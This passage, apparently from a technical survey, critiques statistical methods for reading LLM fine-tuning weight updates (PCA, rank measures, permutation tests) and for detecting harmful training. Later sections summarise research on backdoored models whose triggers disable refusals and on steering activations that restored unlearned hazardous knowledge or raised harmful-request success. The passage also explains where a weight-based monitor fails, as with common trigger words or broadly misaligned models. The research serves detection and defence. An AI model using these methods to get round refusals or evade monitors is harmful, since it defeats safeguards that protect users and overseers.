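The Gram matrix of unrelated updates has L² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After centring, it has n − 1 eigenvalues equal to L² and one equal to zero, so every component explains 1/(n − 1) of the variance. This null baseline for a scatter of models is 33% for four models, 14.3% for eight and 5.3% for twenty. In *A Statistical Characterization of Regular Simplices*, Abramson and Goldstein prove the converse, that n points spread equally along all n − 1 directions only if they form a regular simplex.

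When the components explain equal variance, the axes PCA returns depend on tiny accidental differences. For eight unrelated models, a two-dimensional plot shows 2/7 of the variance, or 29%. Two models can appear side by side even though they are as far apart as any other pair.

A classifier can be just as misleading. Hall and colleagues point out that a flat boundary can perfectly separate any two groups of points when there are at least as many dimensions as points, barring coincidences such as three points on one line. Someone could label eight unrelated models "aligned" or "misaligned" by coin toss and still find a direction in weight space that separates the two groups without error.

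Testing the classifier on new models would reveal the mistake. Per dimension, let µ² be the squared difference between the two groups' true averages, and let σ² and τ² be the variances within the first and second groups. Let m₁ and m₂ be the numbers of points in each. If µ² is less than σ²/m₁ − τ²/m₂, a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) ends up assigning every new point to the second group. Hall and colleagues simulated this with 16 points per group and variances of 20 and 4, which puts the threshold at µ = 1. In 1,000 dimensions, the classifier got about half of the new points wrong when µ was below the threshold. Fine-tuned models could meet this condition if one group trained for longer, because its updates would be more spread out.

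### What centring removes and length adds

If the updates share a direction, so that every pair has the same cosine c, the Gram matrix is L²[(1 − c)I + cJ], where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. Centring removes the J term and leaves the same simplex at a smaller scale, so each principal component still explains 1/(n − 1) of the variance. Eight misaligned models whose updates all contain the same harmful direction would therefore give the same centred picture, apart from scale, as eight unrelated models.

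Centring can have a large effect. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.424 between updates from separate runs that trained the same image model on the same task. For eight updates with that cosine between every pair, the first component explains 50% of the variance without centring and 14.3% with it. To see a direction that all the models share, one can look at the uncentred cosines or add the original model, whose update is zero, to the plot.

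Length can distort the picture in the opposite way, by creating a large component where the models share nothing. Take n unrelated updates, of which one is k times as long as the others. The squared spread along the component that separates it is

L²[1 + (n − 1)k²]/n,

and the other n − 2 components have L² each. With eight models and k = 3, the first component has 8L² out of 14L², or 57%. The plot shows one model far away from a tight cluster, when all that happened may be that it trained for longer or with a higher learning rate. Scaling every update to length 1 before PCA removes this effect. But the scaling also discards how far each model moved, so it is worth drawing both versions.

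### Two groups with a small difference

The case of most interest is a comparison of two groups, such as m models trained on harmful data and m trained on safe data. Let all the updates have length 1, with a cosine of a within each group and a smaller cosine of c between the groups. The eigenvector that is +1 for one group and −1 for the other has the eigenvalue (1 − a) + m(a − c). The other 2m − 2 components describe differences within the groups, and each has the eigenvalue 1 − a. The group component therefore explains

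[(1 − a) + m(a − c)] / [(2m − 1)(1 − a) + m(a − c)].

With four models per group, a = 0.10 and c = 0.05, the first component explains 1.1/6.5, or 16.9%, of the variance. This is only slightly above the null baseline of 14.3% for eight models. Yet the component separates the groups perfectly, with one group at 0.37 and the other at −0.37.

Most of that gap comes from the individual quirks of these eight models. Each group's average contains the direction its members share, plus a quarter of each member's random quirks. The shared directions and the quirks contribute to the squared length of the axis between the two averages in the ratio m(a − c) to 1 − a. In this example the ratio is 0.2 to 0.9, so only 18% of the squared length comes from a real group difference.

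A ninth model trained in the same way as the first group would show this. Projected onto the same axis, it would land at about 0.07, only 18% as far out as the four models already in that group. It would still be on the correct side on average, but a little variation in the cosines could put it on the wrong side.

| Models per group | a | c | First component | Null baseline | How far out a new model lands |
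|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 16.9% | 14.3% | 18% |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.9% | 3.2% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 39% | 14.3% | 74% |

The bottom row uses roughly the cosines that Kawamoto and colleagues found within tasks (0.424) and between tasks (0.014). So differences between tasks can be large enough for PCA to find with only a few models. Differences in alignment may be smaller, so their size has to be measured.

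*PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (Jung and Marron, 2009) gives the general rule for a fixed number of points as the number of dimensions grows. If the variance along a real direction grows faster than the number of dimensions, the angle between that direction and the first component shrinks to zero. If the variance grows more slowly, the angle approaches 90°, so the component is almost unrelated to the direction it seems to show. The real direction needs this much variance because it has to outweigh the total of the quirks over all the dimensions. In the example with four models per group, the angle is about 65°.

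Their theorem also covers the case where several real directions have similar strength. PCA then finds the space that contains them but cannot separate them, so any rotation of the plot would be equally valid. If the first two components explain nearly the same share of the variance, it makes little sense to name the horizontal axis something like "harmfulness".

PCA can still succeed with few data points. Jung and Marron give an example of 56 lung-tissue samples, each described by 2,530 genes, in which the differences between cancer types are strong enough to dominate the first three components.

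### How many runs a test needs

A permutation test can check whether a separation between groups could be due to chance. It reassigns the labels "harmful" and "safe" in every possible way and counts how often the groups differ at least as much as they did with the true labels. A convenient measure of that difference, which doesn't require a plot, is the average cosine within groups minus the average cosine between them.

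The number of possible labellings limits how small the p-value can be. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two labelled groups of three. Swapping the two labels gives an equally extreme result, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Even perfect separation therefore can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With four models per group, there are 70 labellings and the minimum is 0.029. With five, there are 252 and the minimum is 0.008.

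These figures apply only to an axis chosen in advance. Eight models have seven components, and each component has a 2/70 chance of perfectly separating two random groups of four. Someone who looks through all seven has about an 18% chance of finding a perfect separation, if the components behave independently.

A permutation test on pairs of models must shuffle labels across models, not across pairs, because pairs that share a model are not independent. The 150 adapters in *Mostly Reading* form 11,175 pairs, and each adapter appears in 149 of them. To test whether similar documents lead to similar updates, the study therefore shuffled the document labels across adapters. The correlation was 0.122, or 4.4 standard deviations above the shuffled results. The effect was real, but it accounted for only about 1.5% of the variance.

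### Checkpoints and shared seeds

A permutation test also assumes that each model is an independent sample. Checkpoints from one run aren't independent, because a later checkpoint contains all the steps that led to an earlier one. Even in a random walk, the positions after 1,000 and 2,000 steps have a cosine similarity of √(1000/2000), or about 0.71.

Two runs of random steps can produce a plot that looks meaningful. Suppose two random walks start from the same model, take unrelated steps, and save checkpoints after 50, 150, 300, 600, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. PCA on the 12 checkpoints gives a first component that explains about 49% of the variance and separates the two walks perfectly. This component has no overall correlation with the number of steps, because the walks move in opposite directions along it. The second component, which explains about 23%, orders the checkpoints by number of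 steps and doesn't separate the walks. Someone could easily conclude that the first component represents the training objective and the second represents the amount of training.

These 12 checkpoints come from only two runs, and swapping the two runs' labels doesn't change the test statistic, so the smallest valid p-value in a permutation test is 1. Using all 924 possible labellings would wrongly treat the checkpoints as 12 independent models.

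Runs with a common seed have a different problem, which is worst for LoRA because the seed also sets the adapter's initial matrix A. Suppose two runs would make the same change if they could alter every weight, but each has a different random A that stays frozen. For an adapter of rank r on a matrix with k columns, the expected cosine between their actual weight changes is only about r/k, or 0.0125 for rank 32 and 2,560 columns. In practice A is also trained, so the cosine is usually higher.

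Several groups have measured how similar updates are when only the seed changes:

| Source | Task | Average cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* | Predicting brain scans | 0.026 |
| Nikolich and colleagues, low learning rate | Solving maths problems | 0.07 |
| Nikolich and colleagues, 100 times higher | Solving maths problems | 0.36 |
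| Kawamoto and colleagues | Classifying images | 0.424 |

The lowest figure comes from the 15 adapters in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026). The distance between their updates is about 1.396 times the length of an update, close to the √2 of a simplex, so the 15 models would look unrelated in a scatter plot. But the adapters' changes to the original model's predictions have a correlation of 0.934 across seeds. The paper concludes that researchers should compare such adapters by their activations instead of their weights.

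These cosines are all further from zero than chance would make them. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), an earlier paper by Kawamoto's team, gives an expected size of about 0.0002 for random vectors in its set-up. Kawamoto and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient at the start of training, which is the same for every seed and moves all the runs partly in the same direction. They prove this only for a simplified model of early training.

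Holding the seed fixed removes this source of variation, which makes it a good way to compare two datasets, but the result may apply only to that seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that an adapter seemed to improve steadily with more training data at seed 42, and the confidence interval for one of the increases excluded zero. After retraining with three fresh seeds, the average was flat. The interval had accounted for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

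The best design combines the two approaches by training one model on each dataset with each of several seeds. A permutation test can then swap the dataset labels within each pair of models that share a seed. With s seeds there are 2ˢ labellings and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ˢ, so getting below 0.05 requires at least six seeds.

### Six ways to train on the same solutions

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) show how much a shared seed can matter. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same worked maths solutions with six loss functions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates all the solutions, RFT imitates only the correct ones, and RIFT weights them by correctness. The weight updates from these three losses had cosine similarities between 0.967 and 0.977, and the models' accuracy on school maths problems was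 statistically indistinguishable.

All three runs had the same seed, and therefore the same initial A, so their similarity doesn't show that the three losses are nearly equivalent. When Nikolich and colleagues varied the seed, the SFT and RFT updates had a cosine of 0.996 at a common seed, while updates from the same loss at two different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The two seeds still led to much the same solution. Moving in a straight line from one update to the other barely raised the loss, and the strongest output directions agreed almost perfectly.

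Suppose four models are trained, one with SFT and one with RFT at each of two seeds, and that models with different seeds have the same low cosine whichever loss they use. With these numbers, the two-group formula gives a first component that explains over 99% of the variance and separates the seeds. The SFT and RFT models from each seed land at almost the same point, so a plot without seed labels would show two tight clusters that have nothing to do with the training objective.

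Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, produced an update nearly orthogonal to those from SFT, RFT and RIFT, with a cosine of about 0.06. The DPO update was also 13 times shorter, partly because DPO used a tenth of the learning rate and far fewer examples. If all four updates were plotted at their actual lengths, the first component would explain over 90% of the variance and separate DPO from the rest. It would still explain over 90% if the DPO update pointed in the same direction as the others, because a short update stays close to the original model whatever its direction.

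The learning rate also affects the update's direction. Changing the rate tenfold rotated the SFT update to a cosine of about 0.55 with its original direction, so the experiment can't show how much of DPO's difference comes from the loss itself.

The cosines also don't track accuracy. DFT, which rescales each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token, had a cosine of only 0.572 with SFT but about the same accuracy. DPO scored highest of the six, with 93.5%, but the original model had scored 94.0%, so DPO's small update had mostly preserved an ability that the other losses damaged.

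### Detecting harmful training from adapter weights

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) makes one of the most direct claims that weights reveal alignment. The study uses 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten "healthy" adapters come from SFT on preferred answers, with different seeds. Another 14 come from DPO with the preferences reversed, which taught eight of them to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones. Ten more contain steering directions that Paul wrote into the matrices without training, and four are left over from a pilot. Paul fixed the hypotheses in advance.

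The first principal component of the DPO updates, which have about 352 million entries each, explained 20.6% of the variance. It separated the harmful-answer adapters from the unhelpful-answer ones with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

The methods section lists 14 adapters for this analysis, but the results section lists 18. The reported p-values fit 18, so the difference is probably the four pilot adapters, which were also trained on reversed harmlessness preferences. The null baseline is 7.7% for 14 unrelated models and 5.9% for 18. The first component, at 20.6%, is well above both.

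That baseline assumes independent models, but all 14 adapters in the main DPO set share seed 42. Within each objective, they also share their settings and differ mainly in training length, from 50 to 2,000 steps, so they are much more like checkpoints from two runs than 14 separate samples. The pattern resembles that of the two random walks. Paul's first component separates the objectives and has almost no correlation with step count (−0.056). The second correlates with step count (0.589) but hardly separates the objectives (AUC 0.55).

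The 20.6% is far below the 49% in the random-walk example, so the adapters don't behave exactly like random walks. But the pattern alone can't show that the objective matters, since any two training sets might produce it. Each DPO run used only 200 examples. A useful control would be to train on two different samples of 200 harmful-answer pairs and check whether those runs separate just as well.

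Even so, the comparison between the two DPO groups is better controlled than most. Both groups have the same starting model, training method, settings and seed, so neither the learning rate nor the initial A can explain the difference between them. In a pilot with six adapters, the size of the updates didn't distinguish the groups either. The result supports the claim that the choice of preference data makes a visible difference to the weights, at least for this model and seed. That difference could reflect harmfulness or other ways the two datasets differ, such as topic or answer length.

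Paul also trained classifiers on measurements from each layer, such as the size of the update and its alignment with the average healthy adapter. The classifiers reached an AUC of 1.00 on every comparison, with a 95% confidence interval of [1.00, 1.00]. Paul computed the interval by bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the test adapters at random with replacement. An AUC of 1.00 means the two groups' scores don't overlap, so they can't overlap in any redrawn set either, and the interval has zero width however few adapters there are. Paul acknowledges this and says the real uncertainty comes from the small test groups.

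The test set for comparing the two DPO objectives had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in ten. Paul also found that one type of attention matrix shows that a model has drifted and another shows what it learned, but this finding depends on the same five adapters. The AUCs were 0.50 and 0.83, which with a three-to-two split would mean three and five correctly ranked pairs out of six.

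The comparison between healthy and drifted adapters has a more basic flaw, because every healthy adapter comes from SFT and the trained adapters in the drifted group come from DPO. Nikolich and colleagues found that these two methods produced nearly perpendicular updates when both were used to train on harmless mathematics. The most heavily weighted features in Paul's classifier measure how well an adapter's strongest output directions match those of the healthy average. In the maths experiment, such directions had an average similarity of about 0.11 between DPO and the other losses, but 0.99 between two SFT runs with different seeds. The classifier could therefore separate the groups by detecting DPO rather than harm. Running it on DPO adapters trained on the original, unreversed preferences would test this.

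When Paul applied a classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters to the steering adapters, the AUC was 0.00, because every steering adapter had a lower drift score than every DPO adapter. Paul takes this to mean that steering and DPO change the weights in opposite directions. A simpler explanation is that the classifier had learned to recognise DPO and gave lower scores to adapters made any other way. The steering adapters also produced repetitive nonsense. One automated judge marked 99.4% of their answers as unsafe, while GPT-4o found no harmful answers in 300.

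Finally, to connect the weights to behaviour, Paul gave the models 330 harmful instructions and measured how often they complied. Average compliance was 11.2% for healthy adapters, 15.3% for those trained to be unhelpful and 26.6% for those trained to prefer harmful answers. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's drift score and compliance was 0.72.

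A correlation of that size requires no relation within either group. If all 10 healthy adapters ranked below all 14 DPO adapters on both measures, and the order within each group were random, the expected rank correlation would be

3 × 10 × 14 / (24² − 1) = 0.73.

Paul notes that the figure mostly reflects which group an adapter belongs to. Among the harmful-answer adapters alone, the length of the update had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. But longer training increased both, and the number of training steps predicted compliance almost as well (0.986). Showing that the weights help predict compliance beyond the step count would require training several seeds for the same number of steps and checking whether the models with longer updates comply more often.

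## Reading a single update by its rank and strongest directions

Someone with only one fine-tuned model and its parent can still analyze the weight update, ΔW, one matrix at a time, though they can't draw a scatter plot. A common first step is to find the rank of ΔW, which is the number of independent directions it uses. People tend to read a low rank as a small, targeted change and a high rank as a diffuse one. Rank has attracted particular interest because of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that alignment training mostly teaches a model which style to answer in. If that were true, alignment might make only a small, low-rank change to the weights.

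### Five ways to count directions

The singular value decomposition writes an update as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction in the layer's input and each uᵢ is a direction in its output. The singular value σᵢ gives the strength of the piece, and the pieces run from strongest to weakest. If the layer receives an activation a, the update changes its output by

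ΔW·a = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ.

So each piece takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and adds that much of uᵢ to the output. The squares of the singular values add up to the update's squared length, known in this literature as its energy. Direction i's share of the energy is pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ².

Strictly, an update's rank is the number of its singular values above zero. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of them are above zero, so researchers use measures that also take the sizes of the values into account. The table applies five of these measures to two invented updates with ten directions each. The first has one singular value of 10 and nine of 3, and the second has ten equal values.

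| Measure | Definition | One strong, nine weak | Ten equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of σᵢ that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 10 | 10 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σqᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 8.9 | 10 |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 8 | 9 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 3.1 | 10 |
| Stable rank | Σσⱼ²/σ₁² = 1/p₁ | 1.8 | 10 |

The first update is full rank by the threshold count but has fewer than two effective directions by the stable rank. The measures disagree because the strongest direction holds 55% of the energy. The threshold count gives that direction the same weight as any other, while the stable rank depends almost entirely on its share of the energy.

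### What the measures give for noise

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared all five measures with their values for random matrices. The stable rank of a random matrix is easy to work out. If an m × n matrix has independent entries with variance 1, its squared length is about mn and its largest singular value is about √m + √n. Its stable rank is therefore close to

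mn/(√m + √n)².

The stable rank of a random noise matrix is about a quarter of the maximum rank if the matrix is square, and 53% if it is 896 × 128. Altaf divides every measure by the maximum rank so that matrices of different shapes can be averaged. Altaf also made a second noise baseline by subtracting one random initialisation of a model from another. The two baselines agreed, with stable ranks of 0.434 and 0.436 of the maximum for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

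Altaf then fine-tuned all the weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within each article. Within each model, the settings and the number of training tokens (about 1.75 million per pass for Qwen, with three passes) were the same for all four. Altaf also trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen with DPO on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the two answers in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn.

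These are the results for Qwen, as fractions of the maximum rank:

| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy | Participation | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Code | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 |
| Shuffled words | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
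| DPO | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
| DPO, half swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 |
| Original weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |

The instruction-tuning update has a few strong directions followed by a long tail of weak ones, much like the first invented example, so it resembles noise by the threshold count but not by stable rank. By the threshold count, it uses 97% of its possible directions, against 99.6% for noise, and Altaf first concluded from this that fine-tuning looks almost like noise. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its top direction holds 4.2% of the energy, against 0.6% for noise.

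Altaf measured thirteen released pairs of models, with up to 8 billion weights, and found the same pattern. Their threshold counts are between 91% and 99%, and their stable ranks are 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Earlier papers that called fine-tuning updates "high rank" or "nearly full-rank" were therefore right about the count, but a reader who doesn't know the value for noise will easily take these terms to mean that the change is diffuse.

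### Whether the shape marks alignment training

A model's original weights are more concentrated in their strongest directions than noise is, and so is the difference between two unrelated trained models. Finding this in an update is therefore unremarkable, and a claim about alignment needs a comparison with training that has no alignment content.

Instruction tuning doesn't stand out in that comparison. On Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code differ by less than 0.005, and the confidence intervals for the differences include zero. On SmolLM2 the data matters, but instructions (0.025) fall between Wikipedia (0.020) and code (0.034). The comparison is imperfect because the code runs took far fewer optimiser steps, since Python files are long. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, which required more than twice as many tokens, the stable rank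 of the code update moved further from the instruction value on both models.

The preference runs make the point more sharply. On about 190 new pairs, the DPO model preferred the better answer 65% of the time, while the half-swapped control was at chance with 51%. One had learned something about preferences and the other hadn't, yet their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055. This adds to the suspicion that Paul's adapter classifiers detected DPO rather than harm. Stable rank was one of their features, and in Altaf's runs it separates DPO from instruction tuning just as well when half the preferences are reversed. (Altaf's DPO runs also had a lower learning rate and fewer steps, so the method itself may not be the whole cause.)

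The oddest result came from training on shuffled words. This text has almost nothing to learn beyond word frequencies, yet it produced the most concentrated update on both models. On SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of the update's energy. Altaf tested whether this was because the update mostly pushes the model towards common words, but the strongest directions from instructions and code did this too. Until someone explains this result, a highly concentrated update is poor evidence that training was focused on anything.

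The strong directions do depend on the data. Altaf measured how far the top 16 output directions of two updates overlap, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones 0.02 to 0.04. On Qwen, two runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.32, and runs on different data scored 0.20 to 0.22. This overlap ignores sign, so it can't distinguish an update from its exact opposite, which is why it failed to separate real DPO from the half-swapped control. Cosine similarity keeps the sign. It was 0.084 between two real DPO runs with different seeds, 0.040 between the first run and the control, and 0.001 between the second run and the control. Part of the 0.040 probably comes from the first run and the control using the same training pairs.

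Altaf trained no harmful models, so a misaligned fine-tune could still have an unusual spectrum. A handful of runs would be enough to test this. Using a second seed changed the stable rank of the Qwen instruction, Wikipedia and code runs by at most 0.0014, so even a small difference between a harmful fine-tune and its matched control would be detectable.

### The rank of the weights themselves

Some researchers measure the rank of the full weight matrix before and after training instead of the rank of the update. Wu and colleagues did so in 2025, found that the entropy effective rank hardly changes, and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changes the effective rank by 0.13%.

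Altaf then added a random update of the same size to the original model. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real update raised it to 64.5%. The effective rank can therefore stay nearly the same whether an update ruins a model or turns it into a working assistant, so it can't show whether post-training is deep or shallow.

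Wu and colleagues also proposed an edit that shrinks every direction of the update beyond its effective rank. That cut-off is so high that the edit affects only the last 1% of the update's energy. In Altaf's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, the edit had no measurable effect on school maths, while shrinking the whole update uniformly by about a quarter raised accuracy by 3.4 points. Altaf also found no gain from the edit on a benchmark of 198 science questions, although a test that small can't rule out a gain of one to three points.

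### Two checks on the files

Before interpreting an update, it is worth checking that the files contain one. Most released models store their weights in a format called bf16, which keeps only 8 significant binary digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a change of less than 0.00006. A typical fine-tuning step with a learning rate of 0.00002 moves a weight by about 0.00002. If the training program stores the weights in bf16 throughout, rounding can erase every such step and leave the weight unchanged.

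In Altaf's first runs, rounding left 77% to 98% of the weights unchanged and produced what looked like an update. The remedy is to keep the weights in a more precise format during training. In a released model, one can check for the problem by counting the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, these make up 39% of the entries for the DPO stage and 52% for the reinforcement learning stage that followed.

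Altaf also simulated the rounding errors and counted how many directions in each update were stronger than any those errors could produce. Only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% in the reinforcement learning update were. A plot of these two updates or a count of their directions would therefore mostly reflect rounding, though the few strong directions are real.

The second check is whether one model descends from the other. The cosine similarity between the two full sets of weights usually settles this. It was at least 0.99 for all seven pairs of base and instruct models, and between 0.20 and 0.60 for code and maths specialists that had gone through much more training. It was 0.00 between the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B and the main released version of its base model, which don't share a random initialisation. The real parent appears to be an intermediate checkpoint stored elsewhere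 in the same repository, with a cosine of 0.995.

The rank measures did not reveal this. The difference between the two unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the true update's 0.080. The size of the difference would have been a clue, because two unrelated sets of weights of equal length differ by about 1.4 times that length, whereas the true update is 9.8% as long as the weights.

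### A universal subspace

The most ambitious claim about strong directions is that all models of one architecture share them. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, 500 image classifiers and 50 LLaMA models with 8 billion weights each. It reports that a few directions per layer capture most of the variance in each collection, whatever the models' tasks, data or initialisation.

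The simplest form of their method takes the same matrix from every model, pools the columns, subtracts the average column and runs PCA on the result. Each model contributes thousands of points, rather than one as in the PCA across models described earlier, and the components describe directions within one layer.

A subspace shared by fine-tunes of one parent may come from the parent, because the models have most of their structure in common before training starts. Suppose the matrices are W₀ + Δ₁, W₀ + Δ₂ and so on, where W₀ is the parent's matrix and each update is 5% as long as W₀. The updates then contribute roughly 0.25% of the pooled squared length, since 0.05² = 0.0025. Subtracting the average column leaves nearly all of W₀, so the leading components are essentially those of the parent. Five hundred fine-tunes would appear to share a subspace even if their updates had nothing in common.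 Studying what training changed therefore requires first subtracting the parent, or at least the average model.

Kaushik and colleagues mention the difference between their centring and centring that removes the parent. They describe their theory as motivation and say it does not prove universality. The theory shows that shared directions, if they exist, can be estimated reliably from enough tasks. The link they prove between the functions models compute and the models' weights also assumes an idealised case where all models start from the same pretrained weights.

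The objection is weaker for LoRA adapters, which contain only the update, but it still applies. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is δaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and δ is the error signal at its output. Every fine-tune of the same parent starts with the same function from text to a, and on ordinary text those activations tend to lie in a limited set of directions. The updates will therefore overlap to some extent whatever the task. In Altaf's runs, updates from unrelated data overlapped four to six times more than random ones did. This sharing is real, but the common parent is enough to explain it, and an overlap of about 0.2 is far too small to indicate a single common subspace.

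The paper's reference line assumes that every model learned independent directions. That is too weak a baseline for fine-tunes, which may share directions because they share a parent. A better baseline would be a set of fine-tunes of the same parent on shuffled text. The collections trained from scratch, such as ResNet-50 image networks, provide more interesting evidence because a common parent can't explain any directions they share. Separately trained networks needn't have their neurons in the same order, so agreement between their hidden layers would be surprising and worth replicating.

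A shared subspace would be of limited use for judging alignment, even if it were real. If hundreds of harmless and harmful fine-tunes all lie in it, we can't tell whether a particular fine-tune is harmful from the fact that it lies there too.

### Following the strongest directions into the activations

Ranks and subspaces depend only on the weights, but the change each direction makes to a layer's output, σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ, also depends on the input a. A direction with a singular value of 10 changes the output by 1 if the input's component along it is 0.1, while a direction with a singular value of 2 changes the output by 10 if the component is 5. The second direction could be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. It would rank low by variance even though it determines what the model does when the trigger is present.

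In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use an update's strongest directions to monitor a model while it runs. In each layer, they decompose the updates to the two matrices through which the attention and feedforward blocks add their results to the model's running activations. They keep the 20 strongest output directions uᵢ from each update, or 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. As the model processes ordinary conversations, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. If a new prompt produces a similarity outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range.

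The false alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more prompts. If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the newest of n prompts has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, it will fall below 1% after roughly 256,000 prompts, and it can do so sooner in practice because one unusual prompt often sets new maximums or minimums along several directions.

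Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that switch off refusals, and models after "unlearning", which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. For the unlearned models, the monitor had to flag questions about that topic.

| Fine-tune | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, two types of trigger | 100% | 0.6% |
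| Full fine-tuning, multiple triggers | 93.3% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 95.4% | 0.9% |
| Unlearning of biology and cyber hazards (Zephyr-RMU) | 36.2% | 0.7% |

The paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for the backdoors, but its table also includes a result of 66.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor missed prompts in that case because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. The monitor had probably already recorded the backdoor's activations as normal. Other trigger words gave a much better result.

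A case study in the paper compares the method with PCA on one of the poisoned models, which refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present. PCA on the activations separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when the sample contained 313 of them, but failed when it contained only 10, because so few prompts add little to the total variance. A direction taken from the weight update separated them cleanly, whether the underlying request was harmful or benign. That direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a plot of the top two would not have shown it.

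Zhong and Raghunathan also changed the activations along these directions, which tests whether the directions affect behaviour or are only correlated with it. In Zephyr-RMU, this recovered 77% of the original model's score on hazardous biology and 39% on hazardous cybersecurity. In Circuit Breaker, combining this change with a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. The strongest directions in these updates evidently contribute a lot to suppressing hazardous knowledge and harmful responses.

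The method can also help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models, collected the texts with the most extreme activations along each direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what they had in common. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. On suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having fewer emoji directions, so the number of directions is at best a rough guide to how often a behaviour occurs. OLMo's training data is public, and 2% to 4% of it was political, but no direction reflected this.

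Such an audit chooses the directions without training data but needs text to interpret them, so it can find only behaviours that occur somewhere in the conversations. Running the same procedure on random directions would show how many plausible descriptions GPT-5.1 produces when there is nothing to find.

Emergent misalignment would be harder for the monitor to detect than a backdoor. A broadly misaligned model misbehaves on ordinary prompts, so the text used to set the normal ranges would include its misbehaviour, and nothing would trigger an alarm. The audit has a better chance because it involves reading the extreme conversations and doesn't depend on the first ones being safe.

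### Comparing neuron by neuron

Singular vectors of nearly equal strength, like principal components of nearly equal variance, may not be meaningful individually. Neurons avoid this problem because they don't depend on a decomposition. Neuron 500 of a layer in a fine-tuned model also corresponds to neuron 500 in its parent. These shared coordinates weaken the universal subspace claim, but here they let us compare the two models neuron by neuron.

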